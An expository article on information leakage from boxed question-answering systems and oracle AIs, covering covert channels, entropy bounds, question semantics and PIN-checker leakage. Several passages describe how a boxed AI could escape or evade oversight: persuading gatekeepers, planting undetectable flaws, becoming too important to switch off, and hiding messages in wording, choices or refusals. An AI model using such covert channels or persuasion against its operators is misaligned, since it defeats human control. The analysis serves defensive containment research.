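# Information leakage from boxed question-answering AI systems

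## What a boxed question-answering system is and what counts as leakage

A boxed question-answering system is a computer system that people outside can interact with only by asking it questions and reading its answers. Operators box a system either because it holds information that outsiders should not have, such as medical records, or because they do not trust the system itself, as with an AI whose aims they cannot check. A boxed AI that is allowed only to answer questions is called an oracle. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, reserves the term for superintelligent systems and credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The problem of leakage is decades older than the term and also affects ordinary programs.

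Suppose a hospital keeps its bed register on a boxed system. A doctor, the asker, types a yes-or-no question asking whether the isolation ward has a free bed tonight. The true answer is yes. The system shows its reply on a screen. A visitor in the corridor, the onlooker, isn't allowed to use the system but can see part of what happens, perhaps the screen or perhaps only how long the doctor waits.

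The reply might be "Yes, because Mr Hale died this afternoon", which gives the doctor a fact from the register that the question did not ask for. Or it might be "Yes, the isolation ward has a bed", which is what the doctor wanted, but the visitor also reads it and concludes that the doctor has an infectious patient. This is a fact about the asker that the doctor already knew and the visitor did not, so the same reply can be a leak to one reader and not to another.

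Suppose the system replies "Yes, bed 7" when beds 3, 7 and 12 are all free. Any of the three would have been a correct answer, so the system chose which one to name. A simple program might pick a bed at random. A program with its own aims could pick the bed that puts the patient near a particular nurse, or use the bed number as a coded message to someone who can read it. The extra content in the reply is the system's own choice, through which it can influence what the reader does next without saying anything false.

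All three leaks reveal more than the question asked for. We can precisely define what a question asks for by sorting the possible states of the world into groups that share a complete answer (a partition).

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) was the first clear statement of the leakage problem. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, imagined a customer who gives data to a program belonging to somebody else, which he called a service. Even if the service can access nothing else, it can harm the customer by doing the job badly or by passing the data to its owner. Wrong outputs are at least evidence of bad work, but the customer will usually never find out about a leak. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except its caller.

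Lampson's list of ways a service can leak data starts with the crude ones. A service with memory can keep the data until its owner calls it. It can also write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, write it to a temporary file that the owner reads before it is deleted, or send it in a message to the owner's program.

The other routes are harder to spot. The owner must get a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. (A bill that can show any of 1,000 amounts can carry about 10 bits.) The service can also signal through file locks, because many operating systems don't let a program open a file that another program is writing. The service holds a file open to signal a 1 and closes it to signal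 a 0, while the owner's program tries to open the same file and records whether the attempt fails. Two more files serve as clocks, one meaning "bit ready" and the other "bit received", which lets the two programs pass a message of any length. Finally, the service can vary how much it uses the processor or disk, and a program running alongside can measure the changes in the machine's speed. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code will still get a message through if the service has any effect on the machine's speed, though it may take a long time.

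Lampson sorted these routes into three categories:

- Storage channels are places the operating system maintains, which the service can write to and an outsider can read, at once or later. The files belong here, and so do the locks.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine.

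In the hospital, the reply on the screen is a legitimate channel, a log file that the visitor can open would be a storage channel, and how long the doctor waits is a covert channel.

The boundaries between these categories have since shifted. Shmatikov, in the university lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, counts locks as covert channels, and security engineers now commonly use "covert" for storage channels as well. In this wider sense, a covert channel is any channel that was not intended to carry information but that someone can use to convey it. Shmatikov also distinguishes timing channels, which convey information through when something happens rather than what happens.

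A side channel can use the same physical route as a covert channel, but the leak is unintentional. If the hospital's system takes longer to answer when a ward is full because it has more records to read, the visitor who times it with a watch is exploiting a side channel. If the system deliberately delays its reply to tell the visitor something, the channel is covert. An engineer can estimate leakage through a side channel by watching the system run normally. This is an unreliable way to estimate leakage through a covert channel, because a system that signals deliberately may behave quite differently from one that does not.

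Lampson's note first proposes two rules. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, and it must not call any other program. The second rule is sufficient but impractical, since nearly every program needs the operating system. So he relaxed it to let a confined program call programs that the customer trusts, as well as untrusted programs that are also confined. The operating system's designers must then list every channel and block each one, but Lampson doubted that there is a rigorous way to list them all for even a moderately complex system.

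For legitimate and covert channels he proposed a further rule, masking, under which the customer decides what goes into the channel. For example, the customer calculates the bill from a published price list, and the service may only accept or decline the job, much as firms already do with purchase orders. The operating system then makes the program follow the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing it down or adding unneeded disk activity. Where this would use too many resources, a customer willing to accept some leakage may instead just limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

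Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the right amount, but it cannot work for the answer to a question, because an asker who could dictate the answer would not need to ask. Lampson could leave this problem aside because his definition lets the service tell its caller anything. His last resort, limiting how much information gets out, carries over most directly to a boxed system whose answers are themselves the worry.

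### From hired programs to oracles

An oracle's output is a danger to the person who reads it, whereas the hired program's customer can read its output safely and is threatened by the information it sends to someone else.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined this case in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). According to LessWrong, they covered physical security, which questions it may be safe to ask, and the oracle's potential for social engineering, which means manipulating people to get what it wants. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

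A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the reasoning. Much of the physical box it describes would have been familiar in 1973. The machine sits in a shielded cage with no manipulators, and the operators follow the old rule against memory by resetting it after each run. They can also restrict it to a few permitted answers. The oracle could still use those answers to influence people. It could persuade them to release it by offering each reader whatever that reader most wants, including an end to poverty or disease. It could supply designs for a useful technology with an undetectable flaw. Or it could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. Restricting what the operators tell it would help less than one might expect, because a very capable system could infer a great deal from the questions alone.

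*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites role-playing experiments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as evidence that a boxed AI could talk its way out. Yudkowsky played the AI, and other people played gatekeepers who would earn $10 for keeping him in. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence of how often a real operator would give in, but they do count against the idea that a person who has resolved to keep the box shut will do so.

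*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives two reasons to box an oracle even if a clever enough one can always talk its way out. The first is that a good physical box removes every escape route except persuasion. The second is that people who disagree about almost everything else could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, whereas they would never agree on the values of an AI that acts for itself. The second reason seems inadequate, because "Bed 7" was an accurate answer from a system that stayed in its box, and it could still have served the system's purposes. The paper itself acknowledges this problem when it warns that an oracle could steer human development through the content of its answers.

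Developers already isolate AI systems, though less strictly than this. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported in October that OpenAI's most advanced models now train against a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes sandboxed environments as the means of containment during research. Cutting the network connection still leaves a channel through the staff who read what the models write.

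### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

Limiting how much information an answer can carry requires a unit of measurement. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails. Learning which of four equally likely possibilities is true gives 2 bits, and learning which of eight gives 3. In general, n equally likely possibilities correspond to log2(n) bits, so the result of rolling a fair six-sided die gives log2(6), or about 2.58 bits.

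Entropy extends this to possibilities that are not equally likely. It measures how uncertain somebody is before learning the outcome, as an average. An outcome with probability p gives log2(1/p) bits when it happens, so rare outcomes tell more than common ones, and the entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H(X) = sum of p × log2(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because the observer already expects the result of most tosses.

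Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes, on average, from seeing Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y)

If someone rolls a die out of sight and announces "even", three faces remain possible. The uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to log2(3), about 1.58 bits, so the announcement conveys exactly 1 bit. Mutual information also covers unreliable reports. A friend who reports fair coin tosses but gets one in ten wrong at random conveys about 0.53 bits per toss.

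A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information per use that a sender could achieve. If a neighbour leaves a coin on the windowsill every evening, always heads up, passers-by learn nothing from it. The channel's capacity is still 1 bit per evening, because the neighbour could start using tails. With a die instead of a coin, the capacity would be 2.58 bits. The relevant measure is mutual information under normal operation for a side channel and capacity for a covert channel.

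### How much one answer can carry

Mutual information is the same in both directions: Y reveals as much about X as X does about Y. An answer Y therefore cannot reveal more about anything than the uncertainty there was over which answer would come. That uncertainty is greatest when all the permitted answers are equally likely. So for a system with n permitted answers,

I(X;Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log2(n)

If the system can output only "yes" or "no", n is 2 and the limit is 1 bit. This limit applies whether X is the bed register, the doctor's patient or one of the system's own plans, and however clever or hostile the system is.

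If the system may also refuse, n is 3 and the limit rises to log2(3), about 1.58 bits. Silence also counts as an output if the asker can tell it from a reply. To reach the full 1.58 bits, the system must use all three outputs equally often. A system that refuses one time in twenty and otherwise splits evenly between yes and no is limited to about 1.24 bits.

Allowing refusal can leak more than the extra half a bit or so suggests. If a system never lies and cannot refuse, the true answer determines its output, so it can't convey anything else. If it can refuse, it can always choose between telling the truth and declining. When yes and no are equally likely and the system declines whenever a secret fair coin lands tails, the asker learns the result of every toss, which is a full bit of excess information, but gets the answer to the question only half the time.

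The limits are also averages, so a single answer can reveal more than the limit. If someone asks whether a hidden die shows a six, the answer gives 0.65 bits on average, which is under the 1-bit limit for a yes-or-no answer. But one time in six the answer is "yes", and the asker learns the exact face, gaining 2.58 bits.

The number of possible outputs, n, has to include every difference the reader can observe. If the system can reply at once or after a pause, and the reader can tell which, then three answers become six distinguishable outputs and the limit rises from 1.58 to 2.58 bits. The limit is far higher for free text. A 100-character reply using only lower-case letters and spaces could in principle carry about 475 bits.

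A low figure limits how much a system can say, and therefore how detailed a hidden message or persuasive argument can be, but it doesn't limit the consequences of the answer. If the operators ask an oracle whether it is safe to connect it to the internet, and intend to follow its answer, a single bit is enough to get it connected.

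## A guest-list question: separating what was asked from what was added

Ann, Bob and Carl have each told a host whether they are coming to a party, and a boxed system holds their replies. The asker knows none of the replies and thinks each guest is as likely to come as to stay away, whatever the others do. That leaves eight equally likely possibilities, or worlds. Labelled with the initials of the guests who come, they are ABC, AB, AC, A, BC, B, C and nobody.

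The asker types "Is Ann coming?", which sorts the eight worlds into two cells of four. The answer is yes in ABC, AB, AC and A, and no in BC, B, C and nobody. AB and AC differ in whether Bob or Carl is coming with Ann, but that is irrelevant to the question.

### The partition theory of questions

In *Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) aimed to treat questions as exactly as logicians already treated statements. Someone understands a statement if they know what the world would have to be like for it to be true. On the partition theory, someone understands a question if they know what its true and complete answer would be in any given world. The theory groups possible worlds into cells, and two worlds share a cell when the complete answer is the same in both. *Questions in Dynamic Semantics* (Dekker, Aloni and Butler, 2006) gives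 the two conditions that make the cells a partition. Every world lies in some cell, so the question always has an answer, and no world lies in two cells, so it never has more than one.

Potts (2007), in *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, a university lecture, classifies replies by how they fit the cells:

- A complete answer picks out exactly one cell, as "Yes" does.
- A partial answer is compatible with more than one cell.
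- An over-answer picks out only part of one cell. "Yes, and so is Bob" leaves ABC and AB but rules out AC and A.

A partial answer can be informative without helping the asker decide between yes and no. "Ann is coming if Bob is, and not otherwise" leaves four of the eight worlds: ABC, AB, C and nobody. The asker still knows no more than before about whether Ann is coming. Some theories call a reply a partial answer only if it rules out at least one whole cell. Agha and Warstadt (2020) point out that this makes every partial answer to a yes-or-no question a full answer, because ruling out one of the two cells leaves only the other. These theories can't count "If it rains" as even a partial answer to "Should we cancel the picnic?", although it is plainly relevant.

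"Who is coming?" is a finer question about the same party. On the partition theory, it asks about every guest, so each of the eight worlds is its own cell. One question entails another when any complete answer to the first also settles the second, which means that each cell of the first fits inside a cell of the second. "Who is coming?" therefore entails "Is Ann coming?", but not the other way round. "Ann and Bob are coming and Carl isn't" is an over-answer to the question about Ann but a complete answer to the question about everyone, so whether a reply contains too much depends on the question.

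Potts gives a ranking of replies drawn from Groenendijk and Stokhof's work. A reply ranks higher if it leaves fewer cells open, and if two replies leave the same cells open, the one that gives less information ranks higher. "Yes" therefore ranks above "Yes, and so is Bob".

Groenendijk went further and made over-answering a breach of the rules. His chapter in *Questions in Dynamic Semantics* treats conversation as a game between an interrogator and a witness. The witness's statement is "licensed" only if, whenever it rules out a world, it also rules out every other world in the same cell. "Yes, and so is Bob" fails because it rules out AC but keeps ABC. It still counts as an answer under the standard definition, which requires only that a reply settle the question.

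Shan and ten Cate proved in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically* that a reply is licensed exactly when it is logically equivalent to one built from instances of the question with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "everyone". For "Who is coming?" the instances are "Ann is coming", "Bob is coming" and "Carl is coming", so "Everyone is coming" is licensed. For "Is Ann coming?" the only licensed replies are yes, no, and statements that are true in every world or in none. With a guest list this short, a program could check whether a reply is licensed.

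### Dividing an answer's information in two

The licensing test detects extra content but doesn't measure it. Mutual information does. Let W be the world, Q(W) the cell it lies in, and A the answer that the system gives. What A reveals about two things together equals what it reveals about one of them, plus what it reveals about the other to someone who already knows the one. Taking the cell and the world as the two things gives

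I(Q(W),W;A) = I(Q(W);A) + I(W;A|Q(W))

Anyone who knows the world also knows its cell, so learning about the pair is the same as learning about the world. The left-hand side is therefore just I(W;A), and

I(W;A) = I(Q(W);A) + I(W;A|Q(W))

Here I(Q(W);A) is the information the answer gives about what the asker wanted to know, and I(W;A|Q(W)) is the excess information. The excess is what a reader who already knew whether Ann was coming would still learn from the answer.

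Suppose the system always replies with all three guests' plans. The reply identifies one of eight possible worlds, so it carries 3 bits. Ann's plan accounts for 1 bit. Knowing her plan leaves four worlds, and the reply identifies one of them, so the excess is log2(4), or 2 bits. If the asker had typed "Who is coming?", all 3 bits would have been requested and there would be no excess. *Measuring questions*, a paper on the mathematics of inquiry, likewise measures the information requested by a partition question as the entropy of its cells, which gives 1 bit for the question about Ann and 3 bits for the one about everyone.

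W, the description of the world, can include more than the guest list. If the operators worry about the system's own plans, or about what an onlooker might learn about the asker, they can add those to W and use the same formula.

The asker can learn about Bob even when the excess is zero. Suppose the asker knows that Bob will come if Ann does and stay away if she doesn't. Then only ABC, AB, C and nobody are possible, and a plain "Yes" reveals that Bob is coming as well. The excess is still zero because Bob's plan follows from the answer to the question. Dekker, Aloni and Butler describe someone who hides their interest in John by asking whether Judy, whom John always follows, is in Paris. The formula measures only what the system adds to the answer, so an operator who wants to keep Bob's plans private also has to consider which questions to allow.

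### Leakage through wording

A system can leak information without saying anything extra. Suppose it answers "Is Ann coming?" with "Yes" when Ann and Bob are both coming, "Yes, she is" when Ann is coming without Bob, and "No" when Ann is staying away. Every reply is true, none is an over-answer, and all would pass Groenendijk's test. But anyone who knows the pattern can tell from a "Yes" or "Yes, she is" whether Bob is coming.

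The partition theory cannot detect this leak because it treats sentences that are true in the same worlds as the same answer. Shan and ten Cate note that theories of this kind do not distinguish "John is friendly" from "John is not unfriendly". That is reasonable in a theory of meaning, but here the information lies in the rule the system uses to pick its words. Measuring the leak requires A to stand for the exact string on the screen.

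"Yes" and "Yes, she is" each appear a quarter of the time and "No" appears half the time. The world fixes the string, so the total information is the entropy of the strings:

I(W;A) = ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits

The answer carries one bit about Ann and, on average, half a bit of excess. The excess is a full bit when Ann is coming, because the reader also learns Bob's plan, and zero when she isn't. These figures assume the reader knows the rule. An asker who thinks the phrasing is only a matter of style learns just about Ann, while an accomplice who knows the rule and reads over the asker's shoulder can also learn about Bob.

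Designers often want varied wording because it sounds natural. *Using NLU in Context for Question Answering* (2017), which describes a program that answers questions about short stories, lists seven ways to confirm that Beth is in the kitchen, including "Yes", "She is" and "Yes, she is in the kitchen". Its author compares a bare yes or no to the dialogue in bad science fiction films. Four of those forms would be enough to reveal both Bob's and Carl's plans whenever Ann was coming, an average excess of 1 bit. All seven could carry log2(7), or 2.81 bits, in each affirmative reply. Since the rest of the guest list takes only 2 bits, a system with other information to leak could use the remaining capacity for it.

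### When the excess is zero

Suppose the operators permit exactly one string for each cell, "Yes" for one and "No" for the other, and the system always answers correctly. Then the excess is zero, by a short argument:

1. The world fixes the cell.
2. The answer is correct, so the string must be one that names that cell.
3. Only one permitted string names that cell, so the cell fixes the string.
4. Someone who knows the cell can therefore predict the string with certainty, so H(A|Q(W)) = 0, and I(W;A|Q(W)), which cannot be larger, is zero too.

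The conclusion holds whatever W includes, so it covers the system's secrets as well as Bob's plans. It assumes that the reader sees only the string. If the reader can also time the reply, the same string arriving at different times counts as different outputs, and the third step fails.

If the system may err, lie or refuse, the second step fails because the cell no longer determines the string, and something else can influence it. The formula for dividing the information still holds, but the excess need not be zero. The table shows the split, in bits, for several ways of answering "Is Ann coming?", assuming the reader knows the rule.

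| How the system replies | Total | About Ann | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthfully | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrongly one time in ten, at random | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Truthfully, but refuses whenever Bob is coming | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Truthfully, but lies whenever Bob is coming | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lying system displays "Yes" in A and AC, where that is true, and in BC and B, where it is false. "Yes" therefore means that exactly one of Ann and Bob is coming. By itself, this reveals nothing about whether Ann is coming, but anyone who already knows Ann's plan can work out Bob's. The output is still a single yes or no, so it carries at most 1 bit, and all the information it carries is excess.

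Random mistakes make the answer less useful without leaking anything, because they are unrelated to Bob or anything else worth hiding. But operators who find a few wrong answers in a log may be unable to tell whether the errors were random or followed a rule.

Refusals are easier to fix if the operators can specify in advance when the system should refuse. If Ann might not have replied to the invitation, for example, they can make "Ann hasn't replied" a third cell, with "Unknown" as its only permitted string. "Unknown" is then a correct answer like the others, and the argument holds again.

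### Questions with several adequate answers

A traveller who asks "Where can I buy a newspaper?" needs only one nearby shop, no matter which. Linguists call this a mention-some question. In the party example, suppose all three guests drive and the asker types "Who could give me a lift?", wanting one name. "Ann" is a good answer in ABC, AB, AC and A, and "Bob" is a good answer in ABC, AB, BC and B. Both are good answers in ABC and AB, so the answers overlap and do not form a partition.

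Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, proves that the partition theory can handle a question only if it has a single complete answer in every world. The logician Nuel Belnap had called the assumption that all questions are like this the "unique-answer fallacy". Exceptions include mention-some questions and questions that allow a margin of error, such as how many stars the Milky Way contains, give or take ten. If the answer must be a whole number, 21 answers are correct, and a system free to pick among them can convey up to log2(21), or 4.39 bits, through its choice.

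Groenendijk and Stokhof were aware of the problem. According to the documentation of *Questions/MentionSome.lean* in Linglib, a library that encodes linguistic theories as computer code, they first tried to treat a single location as a partial answer to the newspaper question. This doesn't work because negative replies are partial answers too. "Not Carl" rules out some possibilities but doesn't identify a guest.

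An overlapping question has no cell Q(W) to hold fixed, so the formula cannot identify which part of the information was requested and which part leaked. There is no easy substitute. *Lattices and Their Consistent Quantification* (2017) shows that a related measure of how far one question answers another is never negative for partition questions, but can be when answers overlap.

The total information I(W;A) is still well defined, since it depends only on which strings the system gives in which worlds. Suppose the system names the first available driver in alphabetical order, or says "Nobody" if no one is coming. It says "Ann" half the time, "Bob" a quarter of the time, and "Carl" and "Nobody" an eighth of the time each, so the total is 1.75 bits. "Carl" is especially revealing because it means neither Ann nor Bob is coming.

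If the system instead picks at random among the drivers who are coming, the total falls to about 1.36 bits. No correct rule for naming one driver gives a lower total, because the three guests are interchangeable and favouring any of them makes the reply more informative. It seems reasonable to treat 1.36 bits as the amount needed to answer the question and the other 0.39 bits of the alphabetical rule as excess.

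But the random rule depends on trusting the system to pick at random. In half the worlds at least two guests are coming, so the system has a choice of names. It could use that choice to send a reader who already had the guest list a message about anything, at up to 0.57 bits per answer on average. The alphabetical rule leaves it no choice. Operators should therefore prefer the random rule if they fear for the guests' privacy and the alphabetical rule if they fear the system. The same problem arises on a larger scale in a later case, where the system is asked for a proof.

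### Answer sets and inquisitive semantics

Two other families of theory accept overlapping answers. The older one began with the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1973 and the linguist Lauri Karttunen in 1977. Hamblin took a question's meaning to be a set of possible answers. In the lift example, these would be "Ann is coming", "Bob is coming" and "Carl is coming", which need not exclude one another. Karttunen kept only the answers that are true in the world being considered.

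An answer set is useful to an operator who wants to count the answers a system may give. Karttunen's version also shows how much choice the system has in each world. In world ABC, all three answers are true, so the choice can carry log2(3), or about 1.58, bits. In world A, only one answer is true, so the system has no choice. The theory gives no reason to prefer one true answer to another, so the system can exploit the choice when it has one.

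Ciardelli objects that answer sets distinguish between questions that mean the same thing. For example, one set contains "Ann is coming" and "Ann isn't coming", and a longer set adds "Ann and Bob are both coming". Any information that settles one question settles the other, so Ciardelli would count them as the same question. But the two sets differ for a boxed system, because if it uses the additional answer whenever that answer is true, it leaks half a bit on average, the same amount as it leaked with its two ways of saying yes.

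Ciardelli defends a newer theory, inquisitive semantics, in which the meaning of a question is the set of information states that resolve it. An information state is the set of worlds that a person still considers possible. A state resolves "Is Ann coming?" if it lies wholly inside either the yes cell or the no cell. A state resolves "Who could give me a lift?" if it makes certain that at least one particular guest is coming or that nobody is. Knowing that somebody is coming without knowing who is not enough.

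This definition handles overlap easily, but it sets only a minimum on the information in an answer. If a state resolves a question, so does every state that adds information to it. "Ann is coming, and Carl owes the host money" therefore resolves the question about Ann. Critics have complained that this makes rambling replies acceptable under the theory. Ciardelli answers that the theory describes what it takes to settle a question, not which replies are appropriate. This seems fair for an account of meaning, but the operator of a boxed system still has to find an upper limit elsewhere.

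Groenendijk's licensing rule forbids additions, but it permits replies that settle nothing, such as "Either Ann is coming or she isn't". For a partition question, a reply that resolves the question must lie inside one cell, and a licensed reply must be made up of whole cells, so a consistent reply that meets both requirements is a complete answer. For the question about the lift, the operators could permit only the weakest replies that resolve it, which are a single name or "Nobody". That removes the remarks about Carl's debts, but the system still chooses which name to give.

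### Why helpful speakers over-answer

People often give more information than they were asked for, and usually nobody minds. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to imagine situations such as working in a café where a customer asks for iced tea, but the café only has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Most participants did more than say no. They most often added the closest substitute, the iced coffee, and rarely listed everything on offer.

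In a second experiment, the researchers kept the list of options the same but changed the customer's apparent reason for asking, and participants changed their suggestions to match. Only 8% of their replies offered no alternative or other help, and 3% listed every option. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model, listed every option in 42% of its replies when given the same material. This fell to 9% when the prompt included a worked example that explained why the suggestion was relevant. People seem to choose what to add by guessing what the asker is trying to do, and GPT-3 did this poorly without the worked example.

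In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), Robert Hawkins and colleagues model how a respondent guesses what a question is for. The asker has a decision to make and picks a question whose likely answers would help with it. The respondent infers from the question which decision probably prompted it, then picks a reply that scores well on a mixture of informativeness and usefulness for that decision.

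In the party example, a system built this way might infer that the asker needs a lift. If Ann is coming, it answers "Yes". If she isn't, it answers "No, but Bob is" or "No, and neither is Bob". The excess is half a bit relative to "Is Ann coming?", but zero relative to the question the asker presumably had in mind, which was whether Ann, or failing her Bob, could drive. The formula doesn't determine which question to use, so an operator has to choose one before measuring anything.

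Such a reply can also reveal information about the asker to an onlooker, as the hospital's reply did. Anyone who sees "No, but Bob is driving and has a spare seat" can tell that the reply assumes the asker has no transport.

Because listeners expect help, a speaker can also mislead them without lying. In an example that Potts takes from two writers on language and the law, a man asks whether his friend knows where his wallet is. The friend has it in his own pocket, but says that he saw it on the kitchen table earlier. Strictly speaking, this is only a partial answer, but the man assumes that his friend is cooperating and hears "No, but try the kitchen". A system restricted to "Yes" and "No" has much less room to mislead in this way.

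Restricting the system to bare answers can keep the asker from learning something they need to know. Potts gives the example of someone at a fire who asks whether flames are coming through the roof yet and is told that a lot of hot embers are blowing through. A bare "No" would have been correct and contained no excess information, but it could have got somebody killed. If the operators allow only bare answers, the asker has to think to ask about embers separately, and each further question gives the system another answer to send.

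## A PIN checker: measuring what repeated answers reveal

A boxed system at a bank holds a customer's four-digit PIN. Anyone may type a guess, and the system replies only "right" or "wrong". Each guess is a yes-or-no question with one permitted reply per cell, so the excess information is zero. A thief who tries every number will still learn the PIN, using only answers the bank meant to give.

Suppose all 10,000 PINs are equally likely and the thief tries 4831. The PIN fixes the reply, so the mutual information between them is the entropy of the reply:

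0.0001 × log2(10,000) + 0.9999 × log2(10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits

The loss looks negligible next to the log2(10,000), or about 13.29, bits of uncertainty the thief started with. In *An introduction to Quantitative Information Flow (QIF)*, Boreale (2013) does the same calculation for a five-digit PIN, gets about 0.0002 bits and concludes, not quite seriously, that the PIN is safe.

The thief's chance of naming the PIN gives a different picture. Before any reply, one attempt succeeds 1 time in 10,000. After the reply to 4831, the thief either knows the PIN or picks one of the 9,999 that remain:

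(1/10,000 × 1) + (9,999/10,000 × 1/9,999) = 2/10,000

The reply has doubled the chance. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, so by this measure the same reply leaks exactly 1 bit.

Both measures belong to quantitative information flow, the study of how much of a secret a program's outputs reveal. An older and stricter standard, noninterference, requires that the outputs not depend on the secret at all. No useful PIN checker can meet it, because a useful checker must reply differently to right and wrong PINs.

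### Why Smith preferred min-entropy

The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith argued for min-entropy in 2009, when most researchers in the field were settling on mutual information. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces his argument. Smith accepted that mutual information is zero exactly when a program satisfies noninterference, but he objected that its other values don't show how easily an adversary could guess the secret. Even if 27 bits of uncertainty remain by this measure, an engineer can't conclude that the adversary has little chance of guessing it.

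He compared two programs, each holding a random secret number. With a 32-bit secret, they work as follows:

- The first program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
- The second program always outputs the last 5 bits of the secret.

The first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight. Someone who sees the second program's output still has only a 1 in 2^27 (about 134 million) chance of guessing the secret. By mutual information, though, the second program looks slightly worse, because it leaks 5 bits and the first leaks about 4.17.

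Smith's alternative starts from the chance of a correct guess, which he called vulnerability. The vulnerability of a secret X is the probability of its likeliest value:

V(X) = largest p(x)

After an output Y, the vulnerability V(X given Y) is the average, over the possible outputs, of the probability of the likeliest remaining value. Taking log2(1/V) turns each figure into bits of min-entropy, and the leakage is the drop:

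leakage = log2(1/V(X)) − log2(1/V(X given Y))

If a program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same secret and input, and all values of the secret are equally likely, this measure equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The first program has 2^29 + 1 possible outputs and leaks about 29 bits, while the second has 32 and leaks 5. The more dangerous program, the first, now ranks higher.

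Min-entropy also misses some differences between programs. A program that reveals whether the PIN is even has two outputs, like the checker, so it also leaks 1 bit by this measure. The two programs are equally useful to a thief with one attempt left, who has a 2 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN with the help of either. But the first program halves the list of candidates, while a "wrong" from the checker removes only one. Mutual information reflects this difference, since it is 1 bit for the first program and 0.0015 bits for the checker.

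Smith knew that judging a program by a single guess might seem unreasonable. He argued that m guesses succeed with probability at most m times the vulnerability, so if a practical number of guesses is dangerous, one guess must already have a noticeable chance of success. This is reassuring for large secrets, but with only 10,000 candidates and no limit on guesses, the number of candidates left matters much more.

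Both figures are also averages over secrets. In Boreale's example, a program holds the identity of one of a billion people, exactly one of whom is at least 2.20 metres tall, and reveals only whether the person it holds is that tall. The min-entropy leakage is 1 bit out of about 30, but if the secret is the tall person, the program identifies them completely.

### The lattice of information

Some programs can be compared by what they reveal without using probabilities. Landauer and Redmond showed in *A lattice of information* (1993) how to order the information that programs give out. A deterministic program sorts the possible secrets into cells, and two secrets share a cell when the program gives the same output for both. An observer can learn only which cell the secret is in. The guess 4831 makes two cells, one containing 4831 and the other containing the remaining 9,999 PINs.

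If one program's partition is finer than another's, the first program reveals at least as much as the second. This holds for any probabilities and for both measures, because anyone who sees the finer output can work out the coarser one. Many pairs of programs can't be ordered this way. For example, a program that shows the first digit and one that shows the last digit each divide the PINs into ten cells of 1,000, but neither partition is finer than the other.

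The ordering is a lattice because any two partitions have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Suppose one program shows the first two digits of the PIN and another shows the first and the last. Someone who sees both outputs learns three digits, which gives the coarsest partition finer than both. The finest partition coarser than both shows only the first digit, which both programs reveal. *A nondeterministic lattice of information* describes this second construction as a way to find the least secure program that is still more secure than a given set of programs.

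That paper also notes that the 1993 model doesn't cover programs that act at random, or programs whose behaviour the designer hasn't fixed, for which an analyst must assume the worst choice. A boxed system that can pick which free bed to name is the second kind of program. The partition describes what a program's fixed rule reveals, but it can't represent a message that the system chooses to send.

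### How further guesses refine the partition

Each new guess splits the partition further. After the thief has tried 4831, 0000 and 1234, the PINs fall into four cells, three with a single PIN and one with the other 9,997. After k different guesses there are k + 1 cells, so the min-entropy leakage is log2(k + 1) bits, or 2 bits after three guesses.

A thief can also choose each question based on the earlier answers. Köpf and Basin (2007), in *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks*, represent such an attack as a tree whose root holds every possible secret. Each query divides the remaining secrets into groups, and the reply shows which group contains the real one. The attacker follows that branch and picks the next query for the secrets in that group.

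Their small example has four keys, numbered 1 to 4, and three available queries, which amount to asking whether the key is at most 1, at most 2 or at most 3. The attacker first asks whether the key is at most 2. If it is, the attacker then asks whether it is at most 1, and if not, whether it is at most 3. These two queries always identify the key. An attacker who had to choose the queries in advance would need all three, since any two fail to distinguish some pair of keys.

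Bultan (2021) explains in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* that adapting to a PIN checker's replies means little more than not repeating a guess and stopping at "right". Adapting matters far more when the replies are informative.

However clever the attacker, the number of possible replies limits the total leakage. Suppose a deterministic program has n possible replies and the attacker may make k queries:

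1. The attacker's plan fixes the first query. The first reply fixes the second query, the first two replies fix the third, and so on.
2. Someone who knows the plan can therefore reconstruct the whole attack from the list of replies alone.
3. There are at most n choices for each of the k replies, so there are at most n^k lists.
4. The secret determines which list appears. The whole attack is thus equivalent to running one program with at most n^k outputs.
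5. One such program leaks at most log2(n^k) bits, which is k × log2(n).

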